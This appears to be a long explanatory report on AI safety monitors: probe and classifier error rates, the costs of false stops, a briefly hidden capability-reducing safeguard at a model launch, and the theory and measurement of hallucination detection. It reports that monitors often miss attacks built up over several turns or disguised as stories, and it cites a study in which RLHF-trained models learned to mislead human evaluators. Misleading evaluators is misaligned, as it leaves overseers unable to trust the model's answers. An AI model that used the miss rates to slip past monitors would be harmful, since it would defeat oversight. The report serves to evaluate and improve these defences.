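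False alarms are hard to avoid in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers ask similar questions. A student may ask how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, and a programmer may ask for a list of weaknesses in their own code. The researchers measured false alarms on harmless security questions separately from those on ordinary requests, which in this test were all about coding. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted as a judge.

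| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Direct requests for attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks built up over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised in a story missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

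The probe was almost ten times as likely to flag a harmless security question as an ordinary coding request. If the errors were independent, someone who asked ten such security questions would have a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. Even the 0.7% false-alarm rate on ordinary requests is too high for a monitor that stops people automatically. If 100 of every million requests were attacks, the probe would catch about 91 and wrongly flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only 1.3% of the requests it flagged would be attacks.

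#### Finding one bad sentence in a very long prompt

Very long prompts make the trade-off harder. A user can paste hundreds of thousands of tokens of code into Gemini, and an attacker can hide one harmful request among them. A simple linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of such attacks, because a few bad tokens hardly change the average.

A probe can instead use the highest score anywhere in the prompt, but then every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. Two probes of this kind missed none of the hidden attacks but wrongly flagged 44% and 82% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the hidden attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

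#### When the probe asks for a second opinion

Kramár and colleagues combined the Gemini probe with a language model by setting two thresholds. The system accepts requests that score below the lower threshold and immediately flags those that score above the upper one. It sends only the cases in between to the language model. A harmless request that the probe scores above the upper threshold is therefore flagged without a second check. Anthropic's system, by contrast, sends every high-scoring request to the larger classifier.

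The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model judge. When it deferred to Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 8% of cases, the combination had a lower error than either alone. A cheaper version of the combination, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, also had a lower error than Flash. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

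The error in this comparison is also weighted. The researchers counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The selected probe had a weighted error of only 2.6%, although it missed 42.5% of the attacks disguised in stories. Those weights make sense for a general chatbot with few attackers, but a company that sells Gemini to security teams would probably want different ones.

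Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't do much against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### What a stop costs the customer

A false alarm that the second check doesn't catch interrupts someone's work. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude, if a classifier stops a response midway, Anthropic still charges for the prompt and for the partial text that the developer has to discard.

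Suppose Claude Fable 5 receives a prompt of 2,000 tokens and a classifier stops it after 300 tokens of output. At Fable 5's launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the customer pays 2 cents for the prompt and 1.5 cents for the unusable text. If another model takes over, Anthropic charges separately for that model's answer but credits part of the cost of processing the conversation again.

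When the classifier acts before any output appears, Anthropic charges for refusals over biology, the development of competing AI models, or attempts to extract Claude's private reasoning, but not for refusals over cyber harm. Anthropic says it charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose the categories in which it measured few false positives as of September 2026. The exclusion of cyber harm fits the Gemini results.

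The money lost is usually a small part of the harm from a false alarm. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the message that led to the refusal, or to clear the conversation, because otherwise Claude will keep refusing. A user can therefore lose everything they have explained so far if a false alarm comes late in a long piece of work.

Switching to another model avoids this but may lower the quality of what follows. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, its apps notify users of Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 about the switch and label which model answered. The conversation stays with the less capable model until the user changes it back, which may set off the same alarm if the original message is still there. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case an alarm pauses the conversation and they can edit the message.

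The classifiers check files, search results and anything else that Claude reads, as well as the user's own messages, so a web page about malware could set off an alarm and interrupt a response to someone who never mentioned malware. A model that reads 50 pages to complete a task gives the classifier many more chances to be wrong than one that answers a single question.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives an idea of how stopping a model midway affects long tasks. The two are the same model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical coding tasks, a classifier stopped Fable 5 in 20.9% of attempts, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 finished the work. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5. If the safeguards did not affect the other attempts, they lowered the score in the interrupted attempts by about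 18 percentage points.

Most people's work sets off the classifiers much less often. Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers acted in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. Developers may not know how often their own customers get refusals, because a refusal reaches their software as a successful response. Tools that count only errors will miss refusals, so Anthropic advises recording them separately.

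### What Anthropic hid at the launch of Fable 5

Users can at least complain about a stop they can see. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one of its safeguards gave users no sign that it had acted. Press coverage of the reversal that followed was extensive and sometimes contradictory, but the main points are clear from Anthropic's own statements.

The launch post described three visible safeguards, one each for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). If a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead and the user would see a notice. Anthropic said it had tuned these classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes flag harmless requests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* said that examples of the cyber and biology filters at work were already spreading online, and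 that the filters "appear quite sensitive".

A fourth safeguard appeared only in the 319-page system card, not in the launch post. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The safeguard applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as work on the systems that train them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's activations or adding small sets of trained weights. Users would not see a notice, and no other model would take over. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

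Anthropic had therefore disclosed the policy but hid each use of it from the person affected. Fortune (2026) reported that critics expected to be told if a tool wouldn't do what they asked.

Two other accounts get the details wrong. WinBuzzer (2026) describes the hidden safeguard as a measure against distillation, but distillation was one of the areas with a visible notice. it-daily's *AI safety controls become transparent* reports that Anthropic quietly sent requests to a less capable model, but the original passage rules out switching models. The current system card refers to the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which fits the passage Willison quotes.

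Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces statements in which the company apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. The company also said that developers who use the model through its web service would get a reason for each refusal. The system card's list of changes for 11 June confirms the new behaviour. The restriction stayed in place, and Anthropic later applied a similar one to Claude Opus 5.5.

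Anthropic explained that hiding the safeguard let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard by changing a request until the notice disappears, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower. The company's claim may be true, but users can't report false alarms they can't see, so nobody outside Anthropic could check it. A researcher comparing Fable 5 with other models could also have recorded a deliberately weakened answer as the model's best.

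### When stopping does harm

A wrongful stop usually wastes time and a little money, but it could do much more harm to a person in crisis. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they want to die. The model begins a kind and sensible reply, but a self-harm monitor reacts to the words "ending your life" and stops it just before the sentence that gives the number of a crisis line. The person sees half a sentence and an error message instead of the number, and may take this as one more rejection.

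The example is hypothetical, but parts of it follow from how monitors work. A supportive reply has to mention the subject, so it can set off a monitor, just as a model's refusal can. Clearing the conversation after a stop, as is usually advised, would also erase what the person had just managed to say.

Leaving such conversations unmonitored is risky too. The Anthropic system card reports that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in some tests of conversations about suicide and self-harm. Changes to Claude's instructions on Claude.ai largely fixed this. Developers who build other products on the models have to write their own instructions, which may work less well.

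Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's replies in such conversations are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the good replies, because supportive replies resemble harmful ones. Its precision is then 27%, so nearly three of every four interruptions would cut off a good reply. If a wrongful interruption is as bad for the person as a harmful reply, precision has to exceed 50% before stopping does more good than harm.

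A service can respond to different alarms in different ways. It can halt instructions for a nerve agent immediately, because the few people who have a legitimate need for them can get them another way. In a conversation about suicide, it could briefly hold back the doubtful sentence and replace it with a message written by a clinician that includes a crisis line number. If the alarm was false, the person would still get a complete reply, though a less personal one.

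## Whether a detector can tell a confident error from a true statement

A detector may miss a confident error, because a falsehood that the model learned as fact may look the same in its probabilities and activations as something it learned correctly.

### A misconception in numbers

The capital of Australia is Canberra, but many people think it is Sydney. Suppose a model has learned this mistake from its training text and gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.96 and "Canberra" 0.04. The token entropy is only 0.17. If a service samples ten answers to compute the semantic entropy, there is about a 66% chance (0.96¹⁰) that all ten will be "Sydney", which gives an entropy of 0. Taking more samples doesn't help, because the estimate settles near 0.17.

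The table compares this answer with two true ones. The model's confidence is equally high for Paris and Sydney. For the bridge, the model's probabilities and ten answers are split among three years, as in the earlier example of semantic entropy.

| Answer | True? | Token entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | No | 0.17 | 0 |
| The capital of France is Paris | Yes | 0.17 | 0 |
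| The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |

No threshold on either measure flags the false answer without also flagging both true ones. A threshold of 0.5 flags only the bridge answer, which is true.

Many hallucinations are much easier to detect than confident errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Three different answers give a semantic entropy of 1.10, so a detector would probably catch this error. The strength of the objection to internal signals therefore depends on how common confident errors are.

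### Errors that resemble recall

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate two kinds of error. Text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago, so a model might say he was born there rather than in Honolulu. They call this an "associated" hallucination because the model draws on a real link between the person and the city. A hallucination is "unassociated" if the model invents a birthplace for someone it has no information about.

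The researchers gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 factual prompts, such as the start of a sentence about where a person was born. A model uses earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. To find out how much each wrong answer depended on the subject's name, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. They counted an error as "associated" if the probabilities changed more than they did for the average correct answer.

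| Llama 3 8B | Answers | AUC of existing detectors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 3,506 | – |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 0.48–0.69 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 0.86–0.93 |

The worst detectors did no better than chance on associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. They also trained the model to refuse questions it would otherwise get wrong and still answer those it would get right. It then refused in 82% of unassociated cases but only 33% of associated ones.

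Associated errors made up 16% of all errors, but the share depended heavily on how well known the subject was, as measured by Wikipedia page views. For the least-viewed subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most-viewed subjects, 34% of answers were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors, so about 29% of the errors were associated. A service whose users ask mainly about famous people and places may therefore make fewer errors, but a larger share of them will be hard to detect.

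This result follows partly from the definition. Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors for depending strongly on the subject, so these errors were bound to resemble correct answers in that respect. The researchers acknowledge this, but they found the same resemblance when they instead disrupted the activations for the name and for the last token. The evidence that some errors closely resemble recall is fairly good. The 16% figure is less reliable because it depends on the cutoff they chose and comes from short completions by a small model.

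### Confidently wrong despite knowing the answer

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They first selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one using its most likely answer and five using random sampling. They then put each question in a new context, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now got it wrong. Finally, they measured the model's certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token and semantic entropy.

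The certainty threshold was set to best separate wrong answers from correct ones in samples of equal size. Still, 10% to 40% of the wrong answers exceeded it, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure. About 20% of the Mistral 7B base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and in the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.9. This is a problem for uncertainty-based monitors because the models people chat with have also been trained to follow instructions.

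These errors recurred across contexts more often than expected by chance. Simhi and colleagues compared each model's confident errors in the child's context with those in another, about two students taking a test. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the errors in either set were in both, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors.

The percentages don't show how often confident errors occur in ordinary use, because the researchers used contexts they knew would cause mistakes. The study also excludes the Sydney example, because a model that had learned the wrong capital would not consistently answer "Canberra" and so would fail the first step.

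The follow-up study has a place for such errors. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sort hallucinations by whether the model has the correct answer and how certain it is of the wrong one:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Has the correct answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Lacks the correct answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The Sydney error would be an "uninformed guess", a category that covers both memorised falsehoods and confident inventions. The study focuses instead on certainty misalignment, which accounted for 9% to 43% of cases.

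*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) calls high-confidence errors "delusions", whether or not the model has the correct answer. It describes them as harder to remove than ordinary hallucinations because they persist even when the model is given evidence against them. If so, asking a model to reconsider a claim may do little to correct the errors that a monitor is most likely to miss.

### Whether trained probes catch what entropy misses

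The main reply to the objection is that a trained probe doesn't have to rely on uncertainty. It learns from statements labelled true or false, so it can use any pattern in the activations that separates the two, including patterns in confident statements.

A detector can most plausibly tell a confident error from a true statement when the model has the correct answer. In *HACK*, adjusting a model's activations reduced errors made despite having the answer by up to 22%, but reduced errors where the model lacked the answer by less than 8%. The activations therefore seem to contain some usable trace of the correct answer. Probes trained specifically on confident errors prevented them better than general methods did, but only by 1% to 5%.

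The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained had a much larger advantage over semantic entropy in long answers, but this doesn't establish that they catch confident errors. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.90 on unassociated errors and 0.60 on associated ones. If 16% of errors are associated, as in the Llama experiment, its overall AUC is

0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.60 = 0.85

The detector is only slightly better than chance on the errors that people have most trouble noticing, but a developer who looked only at the overall figure would think it worked well. A better test would take only the statements a model made with high probability and measure how well the probe separates the true from the false.

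A monitor could also use a different model's activations. Since Obeso and colleagues' probes worked on other models' text too, a monitor built on a model that gets the capital of Australia right might catch the mistake of one that gets it wrong. This would help least with popular misconceptions, because models trained on similar text are likely to make the same mistakes.

### Learning from true statements alone

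These experiments leave open whether a better detector could solve the problem. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether automatic detection is possible even with unlimited data and computing power.

The paper starts with a list of possible worlds and represents each one by the set of statements that are true in it. It calls these sets L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on "languages", a term from learning theory. One of them, K, describes the real world, but the detector isn't told which. G is the set of statements the model can produce, and the model hallucinates if any statement in G is outside K.

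At each step, an adversary gives the detector a true statement. The adversary chooses the order and can repeat statements, but must eventually include every statement in K. The detector can check whether particular statements belong to G or to any given possible world. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on, whatever K, G and the order are.

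The main theorem is that a detector can succeed exactly when it is also possible to work out which world is real from true statements alone. The proof has two parts:

- If a program can identify K, a detector can check the model's statements against K one by one until it finds a false one.
- If a detector exists, a program can use it to identify K by testing each possible world as if it were the model's output. It discards worlds that lack a statement it has been given, and the detector eventually rejects worlds that contain a falsehood. The first world left on the list is K.

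Earlier work by Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed that very few collections of worlds can be identified in this way, so for most collections no detector can succeed.

A simple collection of possible worlds shows why. The statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one world they are all true, and in each of the others only the first n are true, for some n. A model that can produce every statement hallucinates in every world except the one where all of them are true.

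The adversary repeats statement 1 until the detector flags the model as hallucinating. The detector must do so eventually, because statement 1 may be the only true one. The adversary then does the same with statement 2, then statement 3, and so on forever. If all the statements are in fact true, the detector has wrongly flagged the model infinitely many times. A detector that stopped flagging the model would be wrong in one of the worlds where some statements are false. True examples can't settle whether the model hallucinates, because they never rule out a world in which more statements are true.

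The paper's own illustration uses a different collection of sets: the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The paper appears to be mistaken in claiming that no detector can succeed on this collection. The smallest multiple of any number is the number itself, so a program that always guesses the multiples of the smallest number it has received will eventually settle on the right set. The theorem doesn't depend on this illustration.

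### Why labelled errors change the result

Karbasi and colleagues then let the adversary present every possible statement, each correctly labelled "true" or "false". The detector can now simply say that the model hallucinates as soon as G contains a statement labelled "false", and until then say that it doesn't. This works for every countable collection of worlds, because any falsehood the model can produce will eventually appear with its label, and the detector never flags a model that can't produce one.

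In the numbered example, if only the first n statements are true, the detector eventually receives statement n + 1 with the label "false", which shows that not all the statements are true.

The researchers take this as theoretical support for training detectors on labelled errors, as Obeso and colleagues did. The proof does show that labelled errors provide information that true statements don't. But its detector only checks statements against a growing list, while a real detector has to judge statements that nobody has labelled.

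### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model whose probabilities poorly separate true statements from false ones will generate false statements, even if its training text contained no errors.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The researchers imagine a test in which half of the items are valid statements from the training distribution and the other half are errors chosen at random. The model serves as a classifier by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is

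err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of the "Is It Valid" test that it gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training distribution.

The proof uses the fact that each half of the test counts equally, so 2 · err_iiv is the share of errors the model accepts plus the share of valid statements it rejects.

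1. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted can't exceed the probability that the model generates one of them.
2. The share of valid statements rejected is at most δ more than the probability that the model generates a rejected statement.
3. Some of those rejected statements are errors, which count towards err. The rest are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they add at most |V|/|E|.

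Adding these up gives 2 · err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the result.

A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term in the theorem's version for questions is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the model misjudges 10% of the test and δ is 0.01, it will give a wrong answer at least 18% of the time.

Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that the error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

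The bound applies to base models, which have had only the first stage of training and tend to be well calibrated. A model could avoid errors by saying "I don't know" whenever it was unsure, though it would then no longer match its training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training discourages this, because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and deducting three points for a wrong answer. A guess with a 75% chance of being right then scores zero on average, the same as "I don't know". (The paper gives the penalty at 75% as two points, but its own formula, t/(1 − t), gives three.)

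### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem shows how well a monitor would work in a chatbot. The impossibility result concerns whether a model ever produces a falsehood, while a monitor has to decide which sentences are false. The result also rules out only detectors that eventually become right in every case. It doesn't rule out one that catches 95% of errors with few false alarms, which would be very useful.

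The positive result guarantees just as little, because it sets no limit on how many labelled statements the detector will need and assumes that every label is correct. If someone wrongly labelled a single true statement "false", the detector in the proof could keep reporting forever that a perfect model hallucinates. Karbasi and colleagues leave noisy labels as an open problem. Their detector also has access only to the model's statements, so the theorem does not show whether activations contain better evidence.

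Kalai and colleagues' bound applies to the model that writes the text, so a separate detector with a search engine or better training could still recognise errors that the model's own probabilities don't separate from truths. The theorem also assumes error-free training text, so it doesn't cover a model that learned about Sydney from a wrong source. The researchers mention such errors under "garbage in, garbage out" but don't analyse them formally, and they add that later training reduces some common misconceptions.

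### Detectors that measured length

Experiments on real detectors have a different weakness: they depend on how wrong answers are identified. Many studies have labeled answers using ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how detectors' scores change with better labels.

The version of ROUGE in these studies finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, then combines the fraction of each text it covers into an F1 score. An answer that scores below 0.3 counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29 and counts as a hallucination because only one of its six words is in the reference. If the reference is "the city of Canberra", the false answer "the city of Sydney"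 scores 0.75 and counts as correct.

The researchers replaced ROUGE with GPT-4o mini, which checked whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. Three people who reviewed 200 answers agreed with 74% of GPT-4o mini's "hallucination" labels but only 40% of ROUGE's. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both are probably more accurate on ordinary answers.

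The table shows the average AUC of three detectors across three sets of questions. EigenScore measures how much a model's activations vary between several answers to the same question.

| Detector | Mistral 7B, ROUGE labels | Mistral 7B, judge's labels | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE labels | Llama 3.1 8B, judge's labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
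| EigenScore | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

The better labels lowered all three scores for Mistral, but for Llama only EigenScore fell much. The paper's headline drop of 45.9% is also too large. On one set of questions, the AUC for perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of about 31%. The paper gets 45.9% by dividing the difference by the lower score instead of the higher one.

Answer length explains much of the difference. ROUGE penalises long answers even if they are correct, so a detector that gives long answers higher scores will seem to find hallucinations. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. In another test, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing any facts raised the measured AUC on one set of questions from 0.852 to as much as 0.964.

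Length also remained useful with the better labels, because wrong answers actually tended to be longer. When the prompt included example answers, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers gave an AUC of 0.71, just below semantic entropy's 0.73 and above EigenScore's 0.69. Any detector of errors in short answers should therefore have to outperform answer length alone. However, a monitor that stops answers midway can't use the length of the full answer.

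Not all detectors depend on length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) split its answers into four groups by length, and its detector, which uses internal signals, had an AUC of at least 0.95 in each. The AUC was 0.87 on the longest tenth of answers, but there were only 31 of them. Obeso and colleagues' results don't depend on ROUGE, since their labels for long answers came from web searches.

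### How wrong labels limit a detector

Wrong labels cause problems both when a developer trains a detector and when they test it. In training, random mistakes do less damage because they tend to cancel out over many examples. Min and colleagues trained their mathematics detector, TokenHD, on the combined labels of four language models. Individually, the four models had F1 scores between 44 and 71 on one set of problems, measured against better labels. The 8B detector scored 65, higher than three of the four.

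Systematic mistakes in the labels don't cancel out. If the labelling model also treats Sydney as the capital of Australia, it will keep marking that answer as correct, and the detector will learn to let it through. Web search helps with this error, but less with false claims that many websites repeat.

In testing, wrong labels can make a good detector look worse. Let a be the share of items labelled "false" that really are false, and b the share of items labelled "true" that are actually false. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, then

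measured AUC = 0.5 + (a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

With perfect labels, a is 1 and b is 0, so the two AUCs match. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.1, a perfect detector has a measured AUC of only 0.85.

Wrong labels can also make a detector look better than it is if it has learned to repeat the labeller's mistakes, which may have happened with Obeso and colleagues' probes. At the error rates from their audit with planted errors, even a perfect detector would score an AUC of at most about 0.82 by the formula, whatever the share of false entities, but the probes scored 0.87 to 0.90. Either the labels were more accurate on the models' own text than in the audit, or the probes repeated some of the labeller's mistakes, and only more human checking could show which.

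Min and colleagues' test labels, which average GPT-5's and o3's marks, have a similar limit. GPT-5's marks scored 84 to 88 in F1 against that average and o3's scored 79 to 86, even though each model supplied half of the average. A detector's score of 65 should therefore be compared with roughly 85 rather than 100.

Even simple trivia questions need careful labelling. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues first counted an answer as wrong if it didn't contain the exact reference answer. They then removed synonyms, near-matches and other doubtful cases, which eliminated 10% to 45% of the supposed hallucinations. Without this step, some of their "confident errors" would have been correct answers in different words, and a detector would have been right to let them through.

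## Whether detection matters more when the reader cannot check the answer

The main argument for putting more effort into detecting falsehoods than other bad text is that readers may not recognise them. Readers can recognise an insult without a monitor, but a patient who reads "take two tablets every four hours" may not know that the right dose is one. In such cases, a monitor may be the only thing that keeps the reader from acting on the error.

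The expected harm from an error is

expected harm = p × m × D

where p is the chance that the answer contains an error, m is the chance that the reader misses it, and D is the damage if they act on it. The argument depends on m, which is low for an expert and high for a novice.

### The same detector for an expert and a novice

Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of its answers about drug doses wrong, and acting on a wrong dose does 1,000 units of harm on average. A pharmacist misses 10% of the errors and a patient misses 90%. A detector stops 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones, and stopping a correct answer does the reader 20 units of harm. The table gives the results per answer. All the figures are illustrative.

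| | Pharmacist | Patient |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected harm without the detector | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| Harm the detector prevents | 1.4 | 12.6 |
| Cost of wrongful stops | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Net benefit of the detector | −0.6 | 10.6 |

The detector does the patient a lot of good and the pharmacist slightly more harm than good.

This calculation assumes that the reader and the detector miss errors independently. But both may catch the absurd errors, such as a dose of 500 tablets, and miss the plausible ones. The pharmacist catches 90 of every 100 errors. If those include all 70 that the detector catches, the detector would prevent no additional errors. The patient catches only 10, so the detector would still stop at least 60 errors that the patient would miss.

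The formula also applies only to harm that readers can avoid by noticing the problem. For an insult, m is almost zero, so the formula gives an expected harm of almost zero, but insults hurt people because they notice them. The formula can therefore show which readers most need protection from false statements, but not whether false statements matter more than abuse.

### Answers as credence goods

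Economists use the term "credence good" for something whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. Diners can judge a restaurant by eating there, but a driver whose car runs well after a repair still doesn't know whether the part the mechanic replaced was faulty.

Some chatbot answers are credence goods, like a repair whose quality the customer can't judge even afterward. A patient who takes the wrong dose and feels fine doesn't learn of the error and may trust the next answer more, whereas a programmer finds out quickly if code doesn't run. Whether an answer is a credence good also depends on the reader, since a pharmacist can look up the dose in a minute.

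*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes an experiment on generative AI in markets for credence goods. Buyers and experts first trade without protection, then under two rules introduced in random order. In such experiments, "verifiability" usually means that the buyer can confirm which service the expert provided, and "liability" means that the expert must provide one that solves the buyer's problem.

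Links to sources let readers check a chatbot's answer, and courts can hold a company responsible for a wrong one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, although the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. Such liability gives companies a reason to detect errors that their customers can't.

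### How well people spot a model's errors

People seem to be poor at recognising a model's errors outside their own field. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people answers from three models, each with the model's explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.59 to 0.60). The models' own probabilities did better (AUC 0.75 to 0.78), so they contained information about likely errors that readers couldn't get from the text.

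In the multiple-choice parts of the study, participants also answered the questions after seeing the model's answer. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got 37% to 50% of them wrong. In ordinary use, trusting the model would be right more often.

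A longer explanation made people more confident in an answer but no better at judging whether it was correct. In a second experiment, the average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with only a statement of the model's confidence.

Fluency may add to the problem. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, cites a finding that hallucinations tend to be more coherent and story-like than true output. Training can also make wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. After this training, human evaluators misjudged 58.5% of answers to questions about a text, up from 42.9%, and 45.7% of programs, up from 31.3%. They did worse than chance on the questions. With a more general reward,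 the rise on the same questions was smaller, from 40.8% to 48.2%. These were 2024 models, and developers have changed their training methods since.

#### Showing readers the reasoning

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tests whether a model's reasoning helps readers find its mistakes. The participants were high-school graduates who knew some science but probably couldn't solve the problems, which came from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The table gives the share of answers that people accepted as correct, calculated from the paper's accuracy and recall figures.

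| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' results are less negative than their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2. The answers people accepted were most often wrong when they saw no explanation. People who saw arguments for and against an answer did best on wrong answers, but each group had only 25 people and about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the six-point difference from the first group could easily be chance.

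#### Who checks, and when

Readers can detect some errors themselves. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), untrained readers rated true answers as the most accurate, answers with small errors lower, and answers with large errors lowest. *Lies, Damned Lies* cites a study in which people's trust in ChatGPT matched its accuracy fairly well, and those who had come across more misleading content checked more often. But people can learn from errors this way only if they eventually find out about them, which they can't do with a credence good.

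In an experiment with 4,927 American adults, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) found that those with a college degree trusted AI-generated search results more than those without one, so education doesn't necessarily make people more sceptical. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of answers based on retrieved documents, some participants ignored the explanations because they were confident in their own knowledge of the topic. An expert's low m therefore depends on knowing the answer, not just on feeling qualified to judge it.

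*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a worldwide survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying it. People may check more carefully when a mistake would do more harm, in which case m would fall as D rose and the most dangerous errors would be less of a problem than the formula suggests. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how closely people check different kinds of content, so it is unclear whether people check a drug dose more carefully than a film's release date.

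### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers are a useful test because they can easily check citations and have a professional duty to do so. By 10 October 2026, a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Damien Charlotin, the French lawyer who maintains the database, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, usually fake citations. He also includes a few in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI.

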